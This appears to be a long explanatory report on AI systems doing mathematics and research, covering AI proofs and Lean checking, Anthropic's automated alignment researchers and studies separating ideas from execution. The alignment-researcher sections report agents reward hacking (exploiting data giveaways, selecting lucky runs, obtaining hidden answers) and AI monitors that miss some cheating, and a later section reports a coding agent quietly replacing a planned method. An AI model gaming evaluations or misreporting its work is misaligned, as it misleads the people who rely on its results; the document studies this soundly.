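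The other 55% of the papers, about 400, have no Lean code. A specialist who spent two weeks on each would need more than 15 years to check them all. In practice the work would be spread across dozens of fields, and for many of the papers only a handful of people could do it. The papers also depend on one another. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote, so a referee would have to check all three papers to confirm the proof.

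Only ten of the results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. The rest came without an account of which approaches failed and why, which referees usually want because it helps them find weak points.

AI can also do much of this work. Taylor gives instructions that let any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model turn a paper into Lean. If the same models can formalise the remaining 400 papers, reading proofs will no longer be the bottleneck, though people would still have to read the statements. Unlike in Co-Scientist's tournament or A-Lab's fitting program, where software judged software, the kernel checks the formal proof that AI writes and rejects it if it is invalid.

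Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who are among the people who know Lean best, are generally optimistic about AI. But in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, they worry about calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They write that doing this badly would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. If AI added thousands of definitions that nobody had read carefully, every later theorem that used them would inherit their mistakes, and Lean's kernel would accept all of it.

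### Whether AI only searches

A skeptic could argue that AI doesn't have ideas and only tries huge numbers of options until one works. Counterexamples offer a rough test of this claim. A single counterexample disproves a statement about all objects of some kind, and a computer can look for one by generating candidates and checking each. The OpenAI release includes a nine-dimensional counterexample to Borsuk's conjecture, which is about cutting shapes into smaller pieces. By contrast, proving a statement about infinitely many objects needs an argument that covers them all at once. If AI only searched, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of its results.

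*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a count published in early December, reports that counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most-discussed open problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in OpenAI's release, 21% (78 of 372).

By the same count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them, so the list reflects what mathematicians had been writing about, not what AI companies chose to attempt. People found some of the recent solutions with heavy help from AI, so the count measures what people and AI did together.

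But the counterexample test has limits, because a search can also produce a general result. OpenAI's release includes a faster way to multiply matrices, and a program can search for algorithms, as AlphaEvolve did. Trying thousands of lines of argument and keeping one that works is also a search. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems with a 9% success rate, so it was in effect searching for problems the model could solve. Still, the figures rule out the idea that AI succeeds mainly through brute-force searches for counterexamples.

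The more serious doubt is about selection, because a company that tries 4,000 problems and announces 372 can give a misleading impression of how hard the solved ones were. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the Riemann hypothesis removes this doubt because people had named it for decades as the problem to watch. That is a good argument. The forecasting site Metaculus predicted a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and in 2035 a week before the announcement, so few people thought the problem was ready to be solved.

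Specialists' comments on individual proofs suggest that AI finds them by recombining existing ideas, sometimes impressively. OpenAI's paper on zeros of the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Penadés's gene-transfer hypothesis was also assembled from published pieces. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric space with another from a distant field. He was "stunned" to find it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. He calls the solutions "deeply creative", and adds that mathematicians themselves mostly work by applying a few tricks repeatedly. Generating candidates in mathematics may never have involved much more than that.

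### Who chose the problems

People posed or chose the problems in nearly every case. Riemann posed his hypothesis, and Alpöge decided to work on it because he had wanted to since he was a student. OpenAI posed the 4,000 problems in its release, all of which mathematicians had left open. DeepMind's researchers chose the targets for FunSearch. Many of the earlier successes came from Erdős's questions. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes AI's greatest mathematical successes up to August as answers to his problems.

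AI has started to judge which problems matter. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks open problems by having language models from four companies compare them in pairs, then combining the votes with a weight for each model family. It states that the ranking is not an expert consensus. Leech and colleagues used the list to assess OpenAI's apparent proofs, and counted 90 of the 500 problems among them. But people had already posed these problems, and the models were trained on what mathematicians had written about them, so a good ranking may mostly reflect human opinion.

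The ability to pose good new questions is harder to test. Computers have made conjectures for decades. Graffiti, a program that Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote in the 1980s, proposed inequalities about networks, and mathematicians published papers proving or refuting some of them. The Ramanujan Machine, from the Technion in Israel, finds formulas for constants such as π by matching their digits. Such programs can produce almost unlimited plausible statements, and the hard part is choosing the few worth proving.

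In a well-known recent case, a machine learning model found a correlation and mathematicians worked out what statement to prove from it. In 2021 DeepMind trained the model to predict one property of a knot from a set of geometric measurements, and looked at which measurements the predictions depended on. Two mathematicians at Oxford, András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, used the pattern to form a conjecture. Their first version was false, so they corrected it and proved the new one.

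More recent systems propose their own statements and then try to prove them. Ding and colleagues describe such loops as turning the proof checker into an open-ended discovery engine. But the statements serve largely as practice for the prover, and a good practice problem may be of no interest to mathematicians. Better evidence that AI can propose interesting conjectures would be a blind test in which experts rate conjectures by AI and by people, or a count of how many AI conjectures other mathematicians later take up.

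Claude's first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis is a more modest sign. It was meant to answer one question but produced a result about another, which Anthropic's mathematicians thought worth studying. The agents that noticed the repeats in viral DNA also departed from their assigned task. In both cases the model pursued something near the task, and people decided afterwards that it was interesting.

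In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, bases a rule for crediting people on this division of labour. He would subtract from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and give credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a concept. Under this rule Alpöge would get credit for seeing how to use the October argument, but that credit would shrink as the tools improved. If a model could have made the same connection from the same paper, he would get credit only for the choice of problem, and much of that credit would go to Riemann.

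### Proofs that nobody has understood

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal who wrote the Proofs and Prompts essay on formal verification, believes theorems that Lean has checked, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He argues that, from a sceptic's point of view, he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Most mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they have not read, but at least one person had understood those proofs and could answer questions about them.

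For several days in November, perhaps nobody fully understood why the Riemann hypothesis was true, although computers had confirmed that it was. Alpöge acknowledged that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering a large part of the mathematics around it, and planned to study it and explain it to others. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to 13 numbered statements in classical language but does not prove any of them outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those.

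Bessis (2026) opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with a line from the geometer Bill Thurston, who held that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. On that view, a proof that only a computer has followed is unfinished. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives a practical reason for people to understand such proofs: if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 results, they could use them for many other things. He adds that this reason is weaker for anyone happy to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

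Some mathematicians object to the releases themselves. Aaronson reports that the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release and wrote that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". He disagrees with that complaint, but wants his field to press AI companies to behave better. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for authors because some may not understand their own papers.

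The dispute at the California Institute of Technology ended more constructively. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes students' plans for a "Mathathon" there, in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems, with $1 million in computing credits from Anthropic and a matching pledge from OpenAI. An open letter against it, which warned of a flood of low-quality mathematics, quickly drew several thousand signatures. OpenAI dropped its sponsorship as the two sides began talks, and Anthropic and the organisers agreed to end theirs shortly afterwards. By late September the students and their critics had jointly announced that the event would instead seek new proofs of old results. Brian Zhao, one of the students, began collecting existing proofs that are long and hard to follow, including the 1963 proof of the odd order theorem. Gonthier's team checked that theorem by computer in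 2012, so its correctness is not in doubt, but mathematicians still want a proof that they can follow more easily.

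## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Machine-learning research, like mathematics, can be done entirely on a computer. An agent can have an idea, write the code, train a model and see the result within hours. But no proof assistant can confirm that a training method is good. Researchers judge a method by its score on test data, so the reliability of their conclusions depends on the test.

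In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents both came up with ideas and tested them. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five days on an open problem in alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They scored far higher than two human researchers had.

### The task and the score

If AI models become much more capable than people, their human supervisors will sometimes give them wrong feedback without noticing. Weak-to-strong supervision, a set-up that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, imitates this with two existing models. A small model, the teacher, labels training examples and gets many of them wrong. A larger model, the student, has to learn the task from those labels.

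In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student model with 4 billion. In the main task, the models picked the better of two chat replies. In two other tasks, they judged whether a mathematical solution or a piece of code was correct.

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

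PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels, and all three accuracies are measured on examples kept out of training. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that a student that copies its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, scores 0. To score well, the student has to learn the intended task from the teacher's labels and ignore their errors.

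This makes weak-to-strong supervision outcome-gradable, meaning that an agreed measure can score success automatically. Few alignment problems are like that, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the company chose this one because it is unusually well suited to automation.

### Nine agents and 800 hours

Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated workspace with tools for training models. The agents posted findings on a shared forum and could download one another's code. The team removed the correct labels from the sandboxes. To test a method, an agent sent its student's predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR. Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each training run took less than two hours.

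Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR on the chat task was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. With the example figures above, a PGR of 0.23 means the student is right 64.6% of the time, and 0.97 means it is right 79.4% of the time. The agents worked for about 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also chose their best methods using the same test that produced the final 0.97, so some of that score is probably luck. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions made the test data more like practice data. Still,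 luck and extra hours are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.23 and 0.97.

### Where the ideas came from

People gave each agent a different starting direction, such as combining weak-to-strong supervision with ways to draw out a model's existing knowledge without labels. According to Clark in *Import AI 454*, the directions were short and deliberately ambiguous, and the agents worked out the methods themselves.

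The team also ran nine agents without any directions. They soon settled on a few similar approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues measured this by having Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculating the entropy of the mix. Entropy is 0 if all nine agents are using the same family and about 3.2 bits if each is using a different one. It fell quickly in the undirected group and stayed high in the directed one. The undirected agents still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers, so the agents did not need directions to outperform them. The directions accounted for much of the rest of the improvement, although the team ran only one group of nine under each condition.

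More detailed guidance made the agents do worse. In earlier trials, they did much worse when the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any testing began. Many of the ideas were again variations on self-training. Others sounded sensible but did not work, and agents that committed to them wasted computing time. The agents also did worse with a fixed workflow, in which they had to propose, plan, code, test and train in that order, than with no workflow. When they could decide for themselves, they ran a quick, small experiment to check an idea's main assumption before starting a full training run.

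These trials were small, and Wen and colleagues have not repeated them at full scale. But they suggest a problem with asking whether AI takes over ideas or testing first, since the agents had good ideas largely because they could test them. A model that only wrote hypotheses, as Co-Scientist does, would have produced a weaker list.

### Two of the methods

One method, which scored 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels using the student's own predictions. The untrained student predicts which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. The method then combines this prediction with an estimate of how often the teacher is right on similar examples. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, the teacher chose reply B, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on similar examples. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability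 on new evidence, reply A still has a 73% chance of being better. The student trains on these corrected labels, and its improved predictions then help correct the labels again.

Another method, which scored 0.75, trains the student on only the half of the examples that it rates best. It checks whether the teacher gave each example the same label as similar examples, because a label that differs is more likely to be a mistake. Examples count as similar if the student represents them internally with similar lists of numbers. The method combines this check with three related signals to rate the examples.

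Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' methods as simple and intuitive, but they call this one "alien". They also report that agents succeeded in many directions that the team had expected to fail. This is some evidence that the agents had useful ideas and did not just speed up what the team would have tried. But like OpenAI's proofs, the methods are built from familiar parts, such as Bayes' rule and comparisons with neighbouring examples.

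### Other data and a larger model

To see whether the methods worked elsewhere, the team applied two of the best from the chat task to mathematics and code, adjusting only their settings. Anthropic reports that the top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the best human-tuned result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's own untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

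The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and data on which chat replies people find helpful. The gain was half a point, within the range of random variation. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* made this its main point, reporting that the results had "vanished in production".

That headline is fair, but the small trial tested only one idea and used a crude way of asking the model which reply it preferred. Anthropic's summary calls the idea the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the one that treats the teacher as unreliable, which had scored 0.78. The failure therefore does not show what the 0.97 method would do in a large model, though it suggests that a high PGR on two small models is weak evidence that a method is generally useful. Wen and colleagues note that the agents tended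 to exploit features of the particular data and models they worked with.

### Cheating on the test

Some agents raised their scores by reward hacking. They exploited accidental patterns in the mathematics and coding data that pointed to the right answers, selected runs that scored well by chance, and in some cases obtained answers the team had meant to hide. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. None of the researchers had predicted these methods, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

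The team had balanced the data to remove obvious giveaways and included a second set of test examples from different sources to expose methods that fit only the training data. But some of the accidental patterns were present in both sets, so methods that exploited them passed the second test too. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets, as they did with mathematics and code.

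The PGR server was an external check, but a weaker one than Lean's kernel, because a high PGR may come from a good method or a way around the test. Someone has to read the method and the code to find out which. In this experiment, people could use the score to rank the candidates, but they still had to decide which results counted.

### The follow-up on ten alignment failures

In August 2026, some of the same researchers tried the approach on problems closer to everyday alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each behaviour, five agents had up to 48 hours to find a training method that improved a small open model's scores on three to five public tests without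 damaging its general abilities.

The best methods improved all ten behaviours on a test the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence of transfer than the April experiment provided.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do this. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human proposals. Those figures exaggerate the agents' advantage, because their best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a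 direct comparison, because the people had no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

Agents did about equally well in the 30 runs where the team gave them a researcher's idea to start from and the 30 where they chose their own. Agents that explored a wider range of ideas did not score higher. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique, which the agents steadily improved over many attempts.

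The finding about variety seems to contradict the April result. One likely reason is that the agents in the follow-up started from a shared literature survey, and researchers had already published good methods for most of these behaviours. Agents may need less variety when the standard approach is sound and mainly needs refining. Chen and colleagues add that the runs without a human starting idea do not show that agents can manage without human ideas, since all the agents had read the same human-written papers.

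A further test partly answered the doubts about production models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the 65% figure comes from the same simulated audit whose score Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise, and it covers only the ten behaviours.

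Chen and colleagues had one AI monitor read the agents' code before each run and another review the records afterwards. The second monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, and none led to a method that the team reported.

The true rate may be higher. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave AI monitors 169 records of research agents that had cheated, some of them while working on a version of the weak-to-strong task. A typical record had 264 commands, only one of which was a cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. Chen and colleagues' monitor only had to notice that something was wrong with a run, which is easier than finding the exact command. Li, Jin and colleagues had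 also planted the cheats in 128 of the records. The result is still a reason not to rely on an AI monitor alone.

### Whether evaluation becomes the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude from the April experiment that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. If agents can try hundreds of ideas cheaply, the scarce skill is building a test that they can work towards for days without exploiting its flaws. Anthropic adds that making many attempts may compensate for a lack of research taste. This only works when attempts are cheap, and a method that needs a month of training on thousands of chips leaves little room for trial and error.

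The researchers also report that they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them. If that holds generally, people could supervise far more research than they could do themselves. But the comparison is an impression, not based on recorded hours, and it leaves out the considerable effort of building the tests. The methods were also easy to follow, and Wen and colleagues expect agents that optimise only for a score to produce ideas that are much harder to check.

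In the April work, people chose the research directions, which Clark suggests was their only meaningful part, but they also chose the problem and the score, built the datasets and decided which results to throw out. Designing an evaluation combines problem choice (deciding what is worth measuring) with verification (deciding what would count as success). The agents took over most of the work between the two.

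Li and colleagues tested whether agents can take over evaluation design too. They asked Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, to build tests for AI research agents and revise them over ten rounds. A test that is too easy cannot measure progress. Working alone, the model built one on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. With one sentence of human direction, it built a test that involved judging replies to peer reviewers, and Opus 5 scored 83. When a person wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material, Opus 5 scored 66 on the same kind of test.

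People also helped after the work had started. Another test had stalled after five rounds, with Muse Spark still scoring above 92. The researchers then split the run in two and gave one half three instructions on how to build the test. Muse Spark's score fell to 64 in that half and to 88 in the other.

These results support Wen and colleagues' claim, with some reservations. The run without human help was a single attempt on a subject the model chose, so part of the difference may come from the subject. Muse Spark also judged the validity of tests it had built itself, which is not an external check.

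Africa (2026) made a narrower version of the claim about evaluation a month before the experiment, arguing in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI was rapidly automating the technical work and that the hard part was turning vague worries into precise questions. People have already done that part by the time a problem has a score.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which even experts' judgement can be systematically wrong. Raising a PGR is a crisp task, but deciding whether a high PGR on small models has any bearing on supervising a superhuman one is fuzzy. People still make that decision and invent the measures. If agents start to invent the measures, any flaw that reviewers miss will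 carry over into all the research that uses them.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry that AI-written studies will make the same mistakes, because the agents share training data and methods. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong about one time in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in five.

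Jan Leike, who worked on the April experiment, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, published that January, he argued that many alignment problems can be given a measurable score, and that agents could try many things and people could filter the results. But he wrote that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025.

Princeton researchers and their collaborators tested agents on research without a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and clearly rejected both.

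The agents' initial ideas closely resembled those of the human authors, and they did all the engineering without help. They struggled to decide what would answer the question. They tested hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, treated inconclusive results as findings, and stopped with more than half their credits unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. A repeat on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

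A high PGR also doesn't show whether an agent had a good idea or carried out an ordinary one well, a distinction InnovationEval was built to test.

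## Experiments that test research ideas and their execution separately

A good result can come from a good idea or from skilled work on an ordinary one. To tell which, researchers have to hold either the idea or the execution fixed, for example by giving similarly qualified people ideas from different sources, or by giving one programmer instructions from different designers. Several teams have done this since 2025, mostly in machine learning, where experiments are cheap enough to run in large numbers.

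### Human and AI ideas carried out by people

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) began with ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some written by human researchers and the rest by an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an earlier study, expert reviewers who did not know the source of each idea had rated the AI's ideas higher.

The team then recruited 43 people with research experience to carry out one idea each. Participants named the topics they preferred, such as factual accuracy or safety, and received a random idea on one of those topics without learning whether a person or the AI had proposed it. Of the 43 ideas, 19 were human and 24 were AI-generated. Participants had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method.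 Fifty-eight expert reviewers then scored the papers and code, also without knowing which ideas were the AI's.

The table gives average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after people carried them out.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
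| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. The human lead after execution is uncertain, because none of the final differences is statistically significant when each idea is one data point. Most become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but those reviews are not independent, since four or five reviewers judged each paper. The evidence is stronger that the AI ideas' scores fell much further than the human ideas' scores, which holds on all four measures even with one data point per idea. Before execution, reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but the study does not establish that the AI ideas were worse.

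Changes that participants made while carrying out the ideas explain little of the fall. Participants changed about three details per idea, whatever its source. Six of the AI ideas required people, such as native speakers of several languages, to rate a model's answers, and participants replaced these ratings with automatic scoring to save money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the result. Participants also spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours against 113), but reviewers gave both groups of projects the same average score for code quality.

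Si and colleagues put most of the fall down to what reviewers could see. Before execution, reviewers had to guess at an idea's "effectiveness", and several wrote that an idea would make a good paper if the experiments worked. With a finished paper, they could see whether the method had worked, and they noticed weak comparisons and high computing costs that they had missed before. An idea's score before execution also poorly predicted its score afterwards. AI ideas rated more exciting before execution tended to produce papers rated less exciting. Ranking hypotheses by how promising they sound, as systems such as Co-Scientist do, may therefore mislead.

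The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, so the scores reflect the quality of AI ideas about two and a half years ago. Repeating the study with a current model would take another 4,400 hours of skilled work, unless AI agents ran the experiments.

### Scientists rating AI hypotheses about their own questions

A much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, June 2026), left out execution and consulted the people who knew each question best. The team collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and a language model extracted each paper's puzzle, background facts and hypotheses. The team removed background passages that gave away the answer, then had 26 models propose hypotheses from the puzzle and the remaining background. Because the puzzle came from the paper,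 the study tested how well models generate hypotheses, not how well they choose problems.

The team asked authors to rate AI-generated hypotheses about their own papers on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and whether they would want to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

The models rarely predicted that something would have no effect, for instance that a drug would not change survival. Human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so far less often. When the authors did predict no effect, none of the models did in 90.6% of cases. Journals publish few negative findings, so the models have read few of them. The authors may also have had preliminary results that pointed to no effect. But the gap remained when the models could search the web or read the paper's introduction.

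Ordinary chat models tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same puzzle, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, proposed hypotheses as varied as the human authors' own. The common complaint that AI ideas all sound alike therefore applies mainly to ordinary chat models.

The scientists were cautious about which hypotheses to pursue. Their willingness to pursue one depended more than twice as much on how likely they thought it was to be true as on its novelty. They also preferred hypotheses close to their own, and the most cited scientists were less willing to pursue any AI idea, however they had rated it. Bao and colleagues suggest that this filtering could explain why the range of topics shrinks when scientists use AI, even if the models suggest varied ideas.

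The scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses and did not rate human ones alongside them. So the study shows which of the AI's hypotheses the scientists liked and what was missing from them, but not whether the AI's hypotheses were better or worse than the authors'.

### Whether AI can judge ideas before anyone tests them

If a model could pick out the good ideas in advance, researchers could save most of the cost of execution. Bao and colleagues had three language models rate hypotheses on the same form the scientists used. The best model's ratings had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists'. The models rated almost every hypothesis in the upper middle of the range, while the scientists gave weak ones low marks. The models also favoured AI-generated hypotheses. On a nine-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave these an average of 6.67 for novelty, compared with 4.36 for the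 authors' own.

Those judges were models from 2025, and a newer one did much better in a small test. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and GPT-6 Astra scored 72 research ideas. Astra's correlation with the experts was 0.59, about the same as the experts' correlation with one another (0.57). If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two judges with a correlation of 0.59 prefer the same one of two random ideas about 70% of the time, compared with 61% for a correlation of 0.35. Astra had generated the ideas itself, so the test does not show whether it would score human ideas fairly.

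In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found a clear gap between models and human researchers on a different task. They showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and counted how often each model preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for random guessing. Human agreement would be lower on an ordinary mixture of proposals, because the researchers had discussed their disagreements first and the team kept only strong preferences.

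Astra matched the experts on every dimension except soundness, which was also where the experts agreed least with one another. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark of models' research taste, cites separate work in which AI judges rated unsound ideas as sound. Si and colleagues' reviewers also mostly overlooked soundness until they saw the experiments. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from judging ideas without experimental results, whether the judge is a person or an AI.

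Bao and colleagues trained a small open model on ratings from the scientists in their study. In 69% of pairs, its biology version picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated more novel, while the best ready-made models were close to chance. But a model trained this way learns what scientists currently like, including their preference for safe ideas.

### Whole papers under review

Another way to judge AI research is to have a system do all of it and send the resulting paper to reviewers. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built The AI Scientist to do this. According to Kirgis and colleagues, three papers by its second version went into blind review at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news story from *Nature*, reports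 that the journal published results from the upgraded system in March 2026.

One acceptance out of three at a workshop shows that the system can produce a passable paper, but gives little evidence of how often it does. Reviewers are also inconsistent. NeurIPS, another leading conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and found that a fresh committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues add that AI papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. Another company, Intology, reported in 2025 that a main conference on language research had accepted a paper from its system Zochi, but people had prepared the manuscript and replied to the reviewers.

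*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* is more useful because it reports the failures. Its two researchers used agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude writing the code, and narrowed more than 135 papers to four ideas. Three of the four projects failed during coding or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper on detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules, which was accepted at a conference that required AI first authors and took 48 of 254 submissions.

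One of the failures shows why it is hard to judge an idea from a failed project. The plan was to combine two published methods so that a program could plan ahead in an unpredictable environment. Training ran into time limits with only 1% of the steps done, and the coding agent replaced the planned method with a simpler standard one, so no score from that program would have tested the original idea.

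Newer agents get much further with the engineering. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical problem they could not solve was a bug in the software that ran them. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it could not fix.

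The original authors still gave the agents' papers only 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five, and both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agents were weak at deciding what to test and when a negative result meant they should drop an idea.

### TasteVal: testing only the design of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides the work between two roles. The Researcher, which can be an AI model or a person, decides which experiment to run and what to conclude from it, but cannot write or run experiment code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the Researcher's instructions and reports the results. It is not told whether the Researcher is a model or a person. Differences in the final score should therefore come from the choice of experiments rather than coding skill.

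The benchmark has eight unpublished tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model on or modelling human preferences. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and at most 120 hours in total. A submission receives a score within about ten minutes, but a separate score that the Researcher never sees decides the result.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt was the baseline. Each model made six attempts per task.

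The main measure is a compute multiplier. If a model needs only 20 hours of computing to reach the score the expert reached in 40, its multiplier is 2. If the model finishes with a lower score than the expert, its multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach the model's score, divided by 40 hours. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07, meaning that the expert needed less than three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, matching the expert's 40-hour score in about 17 hours.

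The 95% confidence interval for that 2.3 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary enormously between them. Comparing a model's average with the best human attempt favours the humans. The experts also had to work through the Coder, which may have put people who normally read their own code at a disadvantage. Using the Coder did not seem to hold back Opus 4.8, which did about equally well when it wrote its own code. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert, most of which was pay.

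Speed improved faster than quality. Since December 2025, the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, relative to the experts', have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Once a model passes the expert's final score, the multiplier depends only on how quickly it got there, not on how far past that score it goes.

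Part of the skill is predicting an experiment's result before running it. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones. The models' accuracy is about halfway between that of guessing that the score won't change and the best that random variation allows.

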